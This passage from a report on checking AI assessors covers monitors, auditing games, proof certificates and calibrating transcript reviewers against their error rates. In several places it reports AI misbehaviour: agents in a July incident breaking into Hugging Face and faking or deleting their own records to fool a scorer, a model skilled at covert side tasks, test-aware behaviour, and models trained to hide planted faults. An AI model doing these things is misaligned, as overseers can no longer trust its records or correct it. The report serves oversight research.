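The other claim is that monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. But Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The lack of findings is therefore weaker evidence that Mythos 5.1 doesn't behave in these ways than it would be for a model less able to avoid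 detection.

Monitors also depend on accurate records. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in the transcripts that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own records because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakery, all of it small-scale, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. Even a reviewer that detects every violation shown in a transcript would pass a run if the agent had removed the violation from the record.

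### Turning internal activity into text

Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers have therefore begun to monitor activations, the numbers a model computes while it works. In one method, natural language autoencoders, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text.

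The translations are hard to check because nobody can read the activations and write down the correct one. By contrast, a person who doubts a transcript reviewer can reread the transcript.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Anthropic uses interpretability tools (tools for working out what a model's internal activity means) to judge how far to trust its audit. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an AI investigator with these tools went through each audit transcript, and a judge model then scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did.

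cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one. Without that estimate, a reader knows that the audit scores may be wrong but cannot tell whether they are too high or too low.

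On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools for translating a model's internal activity were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Under the logic of ISO 26262, a weak check is tolerable if a strong one backs it up. The other check here is reading the model's outputs and written reasoning, but Lindsey's team expects this to become less effective, which is why it works on internal monitors.

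### How developers check their assessors

OpenAI said that its current monitor for written reasoning would have caught the early activity in the July incident and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor was not running at the time. Henry reasonably treats this as a case for monitoring, but as a test of the monitor it covers only one incident, and OpenAI knew the right answer beforehand.

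OpenAI's October account lists broader checks: more recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitor. Simulated attacks can measure the share of attacks the monitor catches. Audits can reveal real incidents the monitor missed, provided the auditors also read sessions it did not flag.

The monitor described in March passed an easier check. According to Blockchain News, it caught every case that employees had reported independently. If employees had reported 20 cases, the monitor could have caught them all and still had an overall miss rate of up to about 14%. Employees also tend to report what they notice, so the sample probably contained few cases that were hard to spot.

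Anthropic set a more demanding test for a tool that searches for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. In February it committed to building an internal method that would match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and marked the goal complete on 6 October. Anthropic had chosen this human benchmark before it had the tool. However, it judged the result itself, and the comparison does not account for jailbreaks that both the tool and the participants missed.

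Outsiders are starting to test assessors too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators test separate claims about monitors, including that they cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and that they deserve trust themselves. The 99.9% coverage figure supports only the first claim.

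### An auditing game, step by step

In an auditing game, researchers deliberately give a model a hidden fault and see whether an auditor can find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built one large enough to compare automated auditors:

1. The researchers took Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it to have one of 14 faults, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Some copies learned from example conversations that displayed the fault. Others learned from invented documents that described it.
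2. They trained each copy to keep the fault secret. They collected confessions, rewrote them to remove the giveaway, and trained the model on the rewritten answers. For half the copies, they also penalised the original confessions. With 14 faults, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, this made 56 models.
3. An auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with one of the models, usually with one extra tool to help. It stopped after writing 25,000 tokens.
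4. The auditor submitted ten guesses about the fault.
5. Another language model compared the guesses with the planted fault. One match out of ten counted as a success.

They repeated the game 16 times for each model and set of tools, or 896 times per set. These are some of the results:

| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Games won |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
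| A tool that alters the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Choosing how the target's replies begin, with a helper model writing many variants | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue plain text outside the chat format, with the same help | 58.0% |

Earlier versions of the last three tools lacked the helper model and won only about 35% of games, no better than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the auditor's results, because the auditor used it too little, could not separate the evidence from noise or failed to draw the right conclusion. A company would therefore have to test the auditor and its tools together.

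The auditor's best overall win rate, 58.0%, combines very different results for the two ways of planting a fault. With plain-text continuation, the auditor won 86.6% and 82.6% of games against the two groups of models trained on documents. The overall rate implies that it won only about 31% against models trained on conversations. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may not resemble either kind of planted fault, so nobody can say which rate applies to a real audit.

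Success rates also vary by fault. The auditor found deference to users in 41 of 64 games with Petri's material, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a fault concerning animal welfare, successes fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with Petri's material. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the drop to Petri's default seeds, which concentrate on high-stakes sabotage.

These figures are for the first version of Petri and a small model from 2025, so they are not an upper limit for current auditors. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests look more realistic. The new scenarios address the narrow choice of seeds, but measuring a new detection rate would require running the game again.

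Some features of the game make the auditor look better than it is. All 56 models had a fault, so the game measures sensitivity but not specificity, and an auditor that reported ten common faults for every model would face no penalty for its wrong guesses. The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the reported results seem to include those 12.

The game also relies on a language-model grader, which scored each target's responses in 50 scenarios to confirm that the planted faults had taken hold. The researchers had other evidence of the faults, since they had trained them in and the models had at first readily disclosed them. Even so, the reference cases for testing one AI assessor depended partly on another AI assessor's scores.

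### Assessors from the same family

According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and these monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside the companies. For example, OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its own coding agents. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are closer to a model assessing itself, because Claude learns to describe Claude. Anthropic's June and September system cards also contain a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", so a model from the family under assessment reviews the safety argument.

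Anthropic has tested whether Claude models show favouritism when grading transcripts they are told Claude wrote. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that this label raised the scores from Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The small effect on the newer models is reassuring, but the experiment would not detect a judge overlooking a fault because it has the same fault.

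AuditBench mostly avoids the problem by having Claude audit Llama, although a version of Claude Sonnet wrote the example conversations used to train faults into some of the Llama models.

### What DO-330 would ask for

Even at TQL-5, its least strict level, DO-330 would ask a developer for more specific information than a general account of its methods:

| | Examples of what developers publish | What a TQL-5 applicant would provide |
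|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Comparing models' alignment; detecting misbehaviour by internal agents | The exact activity that the tool replaces, and the claim that relies on it |
| Operational requirements | The behaviours that a judge scores, and what the scores mean | What the tool must catch, how often, and in what kinds of transcript |
| Test cases | Planted faults, recorded incidents, simulated attacks | Cases that match the stated use, with results for the installed configuration |
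| Known limits | Anthropic's section on the audit's blind spots; Lindsey's statement about internal monitors | An analysis of whether each known problem undermines the requirements |
| Change records | Numbered versions of Petri | The version behind each result, and what the developer retested after a change |

Developers publish a lot about the limits of these tools. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, so a long list of known problems may indicate an honest developer more than a bad tool.

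Operational requirements are harder to write, since "detect misalignment" is too vague to test. Anthropic's bug bounty goal comes close to a testable requirement because it specifies the human process, the kind of safeguard and the standard to reach. The company could set a similar goal for its audit, such as finding at least as many planted faults as a team of human auditors given the same models.

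Change records matter because the tools change quickly. Petri's launch demonstration used 111 seeds. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the AI Security Institute, and its documentation, *Inspect Petri*, gives more than 170. If one model is scored on the old seeds and another on the new, the difference in their scores may be due more to the seeds than to the models. OpenAI's monitor changed even more, from a single reviewing model in March to four layers in October, so its perfect record on employees' reports comes from a system that the company has since rebuilt.

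## Checking a tool's output instead of trusting the tool

A developer who checks one language model with another needs a reason to trust the second. Makers of compilers and proof tools avoid this problem by checking each result with something much simpler than the tool that produced it. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, tool qualification is a substitute for systematically verifying a tool's output. If a small program can do that verification, the complicated tool does not need to be qualified.

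The strategy suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work, even if they came from a faulty program or a lucky guess. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for the components that must be correct for a conclusion to hold, because nothing else checks them. In this example, the trusted base includes the multiplication but not the search.

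### Proving a compiler correct once

Compilers sometimes produce programs that do the wrong thing. *Compiler verification* (Leroy, 2014) cites a tiny program, with one negation and two divisions, that the widely used compiler GCC compiled incorrectly in versions from at least 3.1.0 to 4.7.2. Such bugs hardly matter for ordinary software, which has many other bugs, but developers of critical software have to do extra reviews and tests to guard against them.

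CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a mathematical proof that whenever its proved part succeeds in translating a C program, the resulting code behaves as the program's meaning prescribes. The proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the people who wrote the compiler or the proof. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, explains that compilers are good candidates for proof because they are complicated programs with a simple specification. According to *Closing the Gap* (2017), CompCert was the first optimising compiler on the market with a machine-assisted proof of this kind.

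*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that the proofs took six person-years and 100,000 lines of Rocq, eight times the length of the compiler.

Leroy (2015), in *How much is CompCert's proof worth, qualification-wise?*, considered how far the proof would go towards satisfying DO-330. It would shorten the tool's requirements, which would no longer need to describe the compiler's internal languages or optimisations. Coq would also check automatically that the compiler's algorithms meet their formal requirements. But several things would remain for people to verify:

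- Coq converts the proved algorithms into about 50,000 lines of ordinary program code, including a generated parser, which is too much to review by hand.
- The proof does not cover the first stages of reading the C source, or the final steps that turn assembly code into an executable file.
- Somebody has to confirm that the formal account of C matches the official English standard. Leroy labelled this step "here are dragons". The account runs to about 2,500 lines, plus 5,000 lines of supporting theory, and its reviewers would need to be fluent in Coq and expert in C.

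Leroy called all this speculation, because nobody had yet tried to qualify a C compiler.

### Checking each translation

CompCert's proof covers every future run, but anyone who changes a proved part has to repair the proof. Translation validation instead leaves the translator unproved and checks each translation as it happens.

CompCert also checks the output of its register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's few fastest storage slots. The allocation heuristics are handwritten and unproved, yet Leroy marks them as needing no further verification, because proved code checks every allocation before the compiler uses it. A bug in the heuristics can therefore make compilation fail but cannot put a wrong allocation into the program.

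For the final steps, a separate tool compares the finished executable with the assembly code that CompCert generated. That tool is unverified, so it is part of the trusted base for those steps.

### A solver that supplies a proof

Kind 2, from the University of Iowa, is a model checker, like the tool BMW used on its driving system. If the engineer's model of a system can break a stated property, Kind 2 prints a sequence of steps that leads to the failure, and an engineer can replay it. *Proof Certificates*, part of Kind 2's documentation, notes that most model checkers offer no evidence when they declare a system safe. Kind 2 instead produces a certificate that a separate program can check.

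The documentation uses a toy component with two inputs. Its output starts at 1, and at each later step it becomes the larger of the previous output and the sum of the inputs. The property is that the output is positive whenever both inputs are. The statement "the output is at least 1" would serve as a certificate, and checking it takes three steps:

1. The statement is true at the start, because the output begins at 1.
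2. If it is true at one step, it is true at the next, because the new output is never smaller than the old one.
3. If it is always true, the property holds.

This is proof by induction, and it covers every possible sequence of inputs. For harder systems, the second part of the proof may have to assume that the statement held for several steps in a row. Finding a suitable statement can take a long search, but the checker doesn't need any information about that search.

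On realistic systems, the three checks involve formulas too large to verify by hand, so Kind 2 passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. That would only move the problem. Tinelli (2015), in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, notes that the major solvers have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of code and that people still find bugs in mature ones. The solver therefore writes out its reasoning as a formal proof, and a small checker goes through it line by line. According to Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, the checker has 5,300 lines of code and uses 444 lines of logical rules. (It also has to run as written, which a sabotaged compiler could prevent.)

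Kind 2 has to translate the engineer's model into logic before it can prove anything, so a translation mistake could lead to a valid proof about the wrong system. To check its translation, Kind 2 uses a second one from JKind, a tool that a different team wrote in a different programming language. It proves that, given the same inputs, the two translations always agree on whether the property holds. This check could miss a mistake that both tools made.

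The certificates shrink the trusted base considerably. The table is adapted from Tinelli's lists:

| What has to be right | Ordinary model checker | Model checker with certificates |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the property describe the real system | Yes | Yes |
| The underlying logic | Yes | Yes |
| The translation into logic | Yes | Two independent translators must not share a mistake |
| The search algorithms, their code and outside libraries | Yes | No |
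| The certificate checker | Not used | Yes |

In the abstract of *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, Tinelli called a fully certifying model checker "not realistic" because modifying the tool is complex and fully detailed certificates scale badly. Later tests partly support this view. Of the problems Kind 2 could solve within five minutes, Mebsout and Tinelli could produce and check a proof of the property for about 80%, and a complete proof, including the translation, for about 60%. Most failures were due to gaps in the solver's ability to write proofs. The whole process took up to about ten times as long as just solving the problem.

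Some of those proofs also used a rule that can justify any formula, as a placeholder for steps the solver could not yet prove. Mebsout and Tinelli described this as temporary, but according to the current documentation, Kind 2 still leaves such holes in its proofs by default. An option makes the holes smaller but probably more numerous.

If Kind 2 produces the proof of the property but not the proof of the translation, the checker still exits with the success code and just prints fewer success messages. A company whose script checked only the exit code would accept the evidence without noticing that the translation proof was missing.

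### NASA's trial qualifications

Between 2014 and 2016, NASA paid for two studies of whether tools like these could meet DO-330. The aerospace company Rockwell Collins led the study on Kind 2 with the University of Iowa, and NASA published the results to help applicants and certification authorities.

*Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, 2017) describes two approaches. The team first prepared a qualification package for the model checker itself, Kind 2. They then left Kind 2 unqualified and used a qualified proof checker to verify its certificates, and found this second approach feasible.

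The first approach requires an analysis of what to verify again for every new version of Kind 2. With the second, Kind 2's developers could replace its search methods without affecting the qualification, provided the certificates still passed.

Checking a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool could save a lot of work. Alt-Ergo, a solver of only about 10,000 lines, went through traditional qualification for use on the Airbus A350. Tinelli reports that this took two to three person-months and about 600 tests, and would have to be repeated for each future version. He considers the same process infeasible for the largest solvers.

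Kestrel Technology led the other study, with Honeywell and a third firm. According to NASA, the study simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, and CodeHawk, an engine for tools that analyse code without running it. Bush, Oglesby and Bhatt also examined theoretical soundness in three categories of tool and ways to reduce the risk of chaining several tools together. Both studies were simulations, so they produced worked examples for applicants but no certification credit.

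### Code and proofs from language models

A language model works well as the untrusted tool because a sound checker will reject a bad proof even if the model is random, opaque, or replaced by its provider without notice.

Tu and colleagues built AutoRocq, an AI agent that searches for proofs in Rocq. Rocq's kernel, a small core, checks each finished proof and accepts or rejects it. In one example, 48 of the agent's 59 attempted steps failed, which took time but did not affect the validity of the proof it completed in under three minutes.

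AutoRocq proved 48.0% of a set of mathematical lemmas (intermediate results in a longer proof) and 30.9% of lemmas from program verification. It also proved 12 lemmas about memory management code in the Linux kernel. A low success rate makes the agent less useful, but doesn't make the proofs it completes less reliable. A stronger model should prove more, and nobody would have to qualify it first.

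Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI-written code. In their system, FORGE, a language model writes Java for a robot controller, and conventional software extracts formal models from the code. Three established tools (Dafny, FDR4 and Isabelle) then check different properties of those models. If a check fails, the language model receives a description of the failure and tries again.

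The researchers tested FORGE on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that hunts for chemical leaks. All 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds. None of 30 single attempts did, although 11 of those did not compile. In another 15 runs, the model received compilation and extraction errors but not the formal check results, and all 15 ended with code that failed at least one formal check. In six of these runs only Dafny caught the problem, and in two only Isabelle did, so dropping either tool would have let faulty code through.

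These results also depend on the software that extracts the models from the Java. The three checking tools check the extracted models, so if the extraction software misreads the Java, the proofs are about a different program. Nobody has qualified that software, and Wei and colleagues accept that engineers should review the evidence before relying on it. FORGE also traces each requirement to the code, but this can show only that an implementation is missing, not that it is wrong.

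### Verifiers in which no model awards a pass

Most tasks that AI agents do have no formal specification. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, tried to keep some of the same discipline by dividing the verifier's work among six language-model roles and giving none of them the power to pass anything:

1. One role breaks the agent's work into claims.
2. Another turns the task into a list of required checks, without seeing the agent's account of what it did.
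3. A critic looks for ways in which the work could pass the checks and still be wrong, or fail them and be right.
4. For each check, separate roles choose a procedure, run it and review the evidence.
5. An ordinary program combines the results by fixed rules. A crashed or missing check never counts as a pass.

They tested this on recorded attempts at computing tasks, with five attempts per task. Some attempts had succeeded and others had failed on 36 of the tasks, and the system ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of those. A system that used the same model to score the attempts did so on 24, and the best published version of that scoring system, which used a different model, did so on about 28. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because a tie for first place counted if it included a successful attempt, and the new system's few verdict grades produce more ties than fine-grained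 scores do.

The verifier also helped an agent while it was working. With the verifier, the agent solved 11 of 12 public problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath instead of 8, 73 of 87 computing tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 software security tasks instead of 37. The work took about ten times as long.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores for anyone considering such a system for safety evidence. In one task, the agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. It ranked the documents wrongly, and the verifier used that ranking as the reference, so it verified the wrong answer. When Sun and colleagues put a stronger model in all six roles, the system withheld full verification. But both models verified another failed attempt by checking it against a database that the agent had repaired.

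Although no model may award a pass, the models remain in the trusted base because they choose the checks and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The final program can only combine what they supply. This guarantee is much weaker than AutoRocq's, where Rocq's kernel does not depend on the agent's judgement.

### The formal statement and the real requirement

Even a perfect checker shows only that a piece of code, or a model of it, conforms to a formal statement. Someone still has to show that the statement expresses what people need. Leroy found this gap between CompCert's formal description of C and the C standard, which is written in English. The same gap is why the first row of the table above has the same answer in both columns.

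The statement may also be empty. An early version of FORGE generated some conditions that amounted to "true is true". All three tools would have accepted these without proving anything about the robot. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates that produced the conditions and added an audit to catch any that remained. This kind of flaw is more dangerous when a language model revises its code until the checker accepts it, because the model may exploit whatever the statement leaves out.

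In the password example, the company could plant 40 decoy passwords and write a short program to confirm that none of them appears in any login command. The program would be easy to verify and need no language model. But it would also pass an agent that copied a colleague's login cookie or used a real password that was not on the list. The program's result would be correct, but the safety case's claim that the agent uses only passwords it was given would be false.

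A longer list of patterns would catch more cases, but nobody could list them all, which is why the company wanted a language model.

### Why a clean transcript has no short certificate

When the transcript reviewer reports a violation, it can quote the passage where the agent found the password and the passage where the agent used it. A simple program can confirm that both quotations occur in the transcript. A person then reads those passages and searches the user's messages to check whether anyone had given the agent the password. The person can do this in minutes without trusting the reviewer, even if the transcript is hundreds of pages long.

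A clean verdict means that no line of the transcript contains a violation. The reviewer can quote many harmless passages, but the violation may be in one it did not quote. Kind 2 can certify a safe verdict because the model it checks has fixed rules for moving from one step to the next, so a single proof by induction covers every step. A transcript has no comparable rules connecting one page to the next, so a clean verdict on it can't be certified in the same way.

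Suppose the company has people check all 214 flags from the earlier example of 1,000 runs, and they make no mistakes. They discard 144 false alarms and confirm 70 violations, so the measured violation rate falls from 21.4% to 7%. This underestimates the true rate of 10%, because the runs that the tool didn't flag contain another 30 violations.

The company can now state, without relying on the reviewer's judgement, that the agent broke the rule at least 70 times. But a safety case needs an upper limit on the number of violations, and to set one the company still has to know how many the reviewer misses. Checking the output is therefore much better for showing that an agent is unsafe than for showing that it is safe.

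When the reviewer judges a run clean, the company could ask for evidence along with the verdict. A conventional program could extract every login command from the transcript, and the reviewer could cite, for each one, the message in which somebody gave the agent the password for that login. People could check this list much faster than the transcript. The company would then also have to trust the extraction program to find every login. If the agent logged in through a script it had written itself, the program might find no login command, and the list would look complete even though that login was missing.

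## Calibrating an AI assessor as a measuring instrument

A clean verdict comes with no proof that a simple program could check, so the company has to rely on the reviewer that gave it. Laboratories rely on imperfect instruments in the same way. Nobody can prove that a thermometer reading is correct, so laboratories measure how large the thermometer's errors are.

### How a laboratory comes to rely on a tape measure

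The international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), as quoted by the accreditation body IAS (2022), defines calibration in two steps. A laboratory first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to values from measurement standards, including the uncertainty in both. It then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. CF Metrologie's *What is a calibration?* notes that the relation may be just a number to add or multiply by. For example, if a tape reads 2 mm short against a standard, its owner adds 2 mm.

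(Machine learning researchers use the word differently. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), for example, it concerns whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Here it has the laboratory meaning.)

After correcting the errors they know about, metrologists estimate the size of those they don't. Bell (1999), in *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement*, does this for a piece of string. Ten readings with a calibrated tape average 5.017 metres. The string has slight bends, so Bell adds 10 mm. The remaining doubts go into an uncertainty budget, a list of every source of uncertainty with a typical size for each:

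- 2.5 mm because the tape's own calibration is uncertain;
- 0.3 mm because the tape has only millimetre marks;
- 5.8 mm because the correction for the bends is a guess;
- 0.7 mm because the ten readings differ.

If the sources are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 6.4 mm. Doubling it gives a range of about ±13 mm around the measurement, which should contain the true length 95% of the time. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the guess about the bends, so a better tape would hardly reduce it.

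The owner also needs a reason to trust the standard that the laboratory used. In JCGM's international vocabulary, *metrological traceability* requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations back to a reference, and each calibration adds uncertainty. According to a note to the entry, traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose, or that nobody made a mistake.

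Instruments also drift. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a thermocouple, an electrical thermometer, whose readings shift in unknown ways after exposure to great heat. Britain's National Physical Laboratory built a version with a small metal ingot inside. When the ingot melts, the reading levels off for a while, and the device can correct its readings using the metal's known melting point. The ingot works as a reference material, a sample with an accurately known property.

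### What carries over to a transcript reviewer

A transcript reviewer's reading is the share of runs it flags. Metrologists might not call this a measurement. Bell, for example, excludes counting and most tests with a yes-or-no result. The *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* is starting to cover such results, since a draft of its fourth edition (JCGM, 2023) has a chapter on examining properties that only sort things into classes. The public enquiry on a later draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) ended in July.

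Reference cases can be used to check an AI reviewer, much as a metal ingot with a known melting point is used to check a thermocouple. A reference case is a transcript whose correct verdict people know without relying on the reviewer. A company uses reference cases this way when it reruns a fixed set of them to detect an unannounced model update. However, a planted password violation may be easier to spot than a real one, whereas every piece of a pure metal melts at the same temperature.

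Traceability is harder to reproduce because there is no national standard for measuring rule-breaking. JCGM allows the reference to be a measurement procedure, so the company could document a procedure in which two trained readers separately apply a written rule and a third settles disagreements. The traceability chain then links the AI reviewer's error rates to the readers' verdicts, and those verdicts to the written rule.

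Some calibration chains place another model between the human experts and the AI assessor being tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 folders of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. This is legitimate if the final uncertainty accounts for the labelling model's errors, but 15 cases are too few to estimate those errors well. The paper calls this a real weakness.

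The analogy between an AI assessor and a measuring instrument is weakest for the causes of error. A tape measure's error depends on a few conditions that its owner can measure, such as temperature, whereas an AI assessor's error can depend on anything in the transcript. A calibration on one set of transcripts may therefore not hold for the next.

### Correcting the flag rate

Suppose the reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 8% of runs. Some flags are violations it caught and the others are false alarms:

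observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the reviewer, that is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. The formula is a calibration in the laboratory sense, because it subtracts the 5 percentage points of flags that the reviewer would raise even if every run were clean, then divides the rest by 0.85. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (November 2025) applies it to language models.

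An uncertainty of plus or minus two points in the specificity changes the estimated true rate almost fivefold, from about 1.2% at a specificity of 0.93 to about 5.7% at 0.97. Below 0.92 the formula gives a negative rate, because false alarms alone would account for more than 8% of runs.

To know the specificity to within two points at 95% confidence, the company needs about 450 clean transcripts with correct verdicts. That precision might be enough for an agent that breaks the rule in a third of its runs. If the agent breaks it in one run in a thousand, the company would need to know the specificity to within about a tenth of a point, which takes about 180,000 clean transcripts.

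The sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 0.80 or 1.00 instead of 0.90, the estimate would be 4.0% or 3.2%.

### An uncertainty budget for the corrected rate

Suppose the 8% comes from 1,000 runs, and the company calibrated the reviewer on 400 clean transcripts, of which it passed 380, and 100 violations, of which it caught 90. The budget has the same form as the one for the string:

| Source of uncertainty | Typical size, in percentage points |
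|---|---|
| The 1,000 runs are only a sample of the agent's behaviour | 1.0 |
| The specificity comes from only 400 clean transcripts | 1.2 |
| The sensitivity comes from only 100 violations | 0.1 |
| Combined | 1.6 |
| Some reference verdicts may be wrong | Not included |
| Real transcripts may differ from the calibration set | Not included |

Doubling the combined figure gives a margin of 3.2 points around the estimate of 3.5%. The interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which includes adjustments for small samples, runs from about 0.2% to 6.7%. An interval that ignored the calibration error would run from about 1.5% to 5.5%, making the estimate look much more precise than it is.

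In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The paper also recommends splitting the calibration items unevenly. For this reviewer, the paper's rule of thumb gives about eight clean transcripts for every violation, because the specificity contributes most of the uncertainty.

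The last two rows of the table may be the largest. The company has no statistics for them, but it should include an informed guess, as Bell did for the bends in the string.

Often the company only wants to show that the rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test for this. If the limit is 5%, an agent exactly at the limit would get flags on 9.25% of its runs. The test sets the pass mark lower, at 7.0%, to allow for chance in the runs and in the calibration, so the agent fails with flags on 8% of its runs. Unlimited further runs would raise the pass mark only to about 7.5%. For 8% to pass, the company would also need nearly 800 clean calibration transcripts.

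If people estimated the rate themselves by reading 500 random runs and judging them correctly, the typical uncertainty would be 0.8 points, half that of the corrected estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when each approach is better. The corrected judge does best when the true rate is near one half and the judge is accurate. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, none of the seven judges the researchers tested was accurate enough to do better than human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini was. With violations in 3.5% of runs, the transcript reviewer would need a specificity of nearly 0.98 to improve on human labels alone.

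The reviewer is more useful if people read the 80 runs it flagged. If they confirm 32 violations, dividing by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives about 36 violations, or 3.6%. The specificity no longer affects the estimate because people have removed the false alarms, and the typical uncertainty falls from 1.6 percentage points to about 0.6.

### Prediction-powered inference

In another method, prediction-powered inference, people read a random sample of the runs the reviewer judged, including runs it passed. The company then measures how far the reviewer's rate is from the human readers' rate, without estimating sensitivity and specificity.

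Suppose the reviewer flags 8.0% of 10,000 runs. People read a random sample of 500 runs from the 10,000 and find violations in 17, or 3.4%. The reviewer flagged 41 of the same 500, or 8.2%, so its rate on this sample was 4.8 points too high. Subtracting 4.8 from 8.0 gives an estimated violation rate of 3.2% across all 10,000 runs.

That simple version trusts the reviewer too much. With this many false alarms, it is less precise than the 3.4% that people found by themselves. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human figure and adds only a fraction of the difference between the reviewer's flag rate on all the runs and on the sample:

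estimate = human rate in sample + weight × (flag rate in all runs − flag rate in sample)

The best weight for this reviewer is about 0.39, which gives 3.3%. A worse reviewer gets a smaller weight. If its flags carried no information, the weight would be zero and the estimate would equal the human figure. Given enough runs, the reviewer makes the 500 human readings about as informative as 750 would be without it.

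That saving is useful but modest. In most of the experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered methods were better than their own test at recognising models that met the limit. They prefer their test because it shows what kind of errors the judge makes, which helps a company choose a judge. No method did as well as a test that was given the judge's exact error rates, so part of the performance lost by using a fallible judge comes from having to estimate those rates.

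### When the correction misleads

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect assessor and 0 for one that flags clean runs as often as violations. Fiedler (May 2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction multiplies any mismatch between the calibration and the assessor's real error rates by 1/*J*. The reviewer above has a *J* of 0.85, so the amplification is small. The two scanners that Mohl and colleagues measured had values of 0.54 and 0.37, which would nearly double and nearly triple the mismatch, respectively.

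Fiedler was mainly concerned with comparing models. Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to calibrate a judge once and use the result for every model it grades. Fiedler tried this on biology questions, where the language model Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (*J* of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38):

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
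|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
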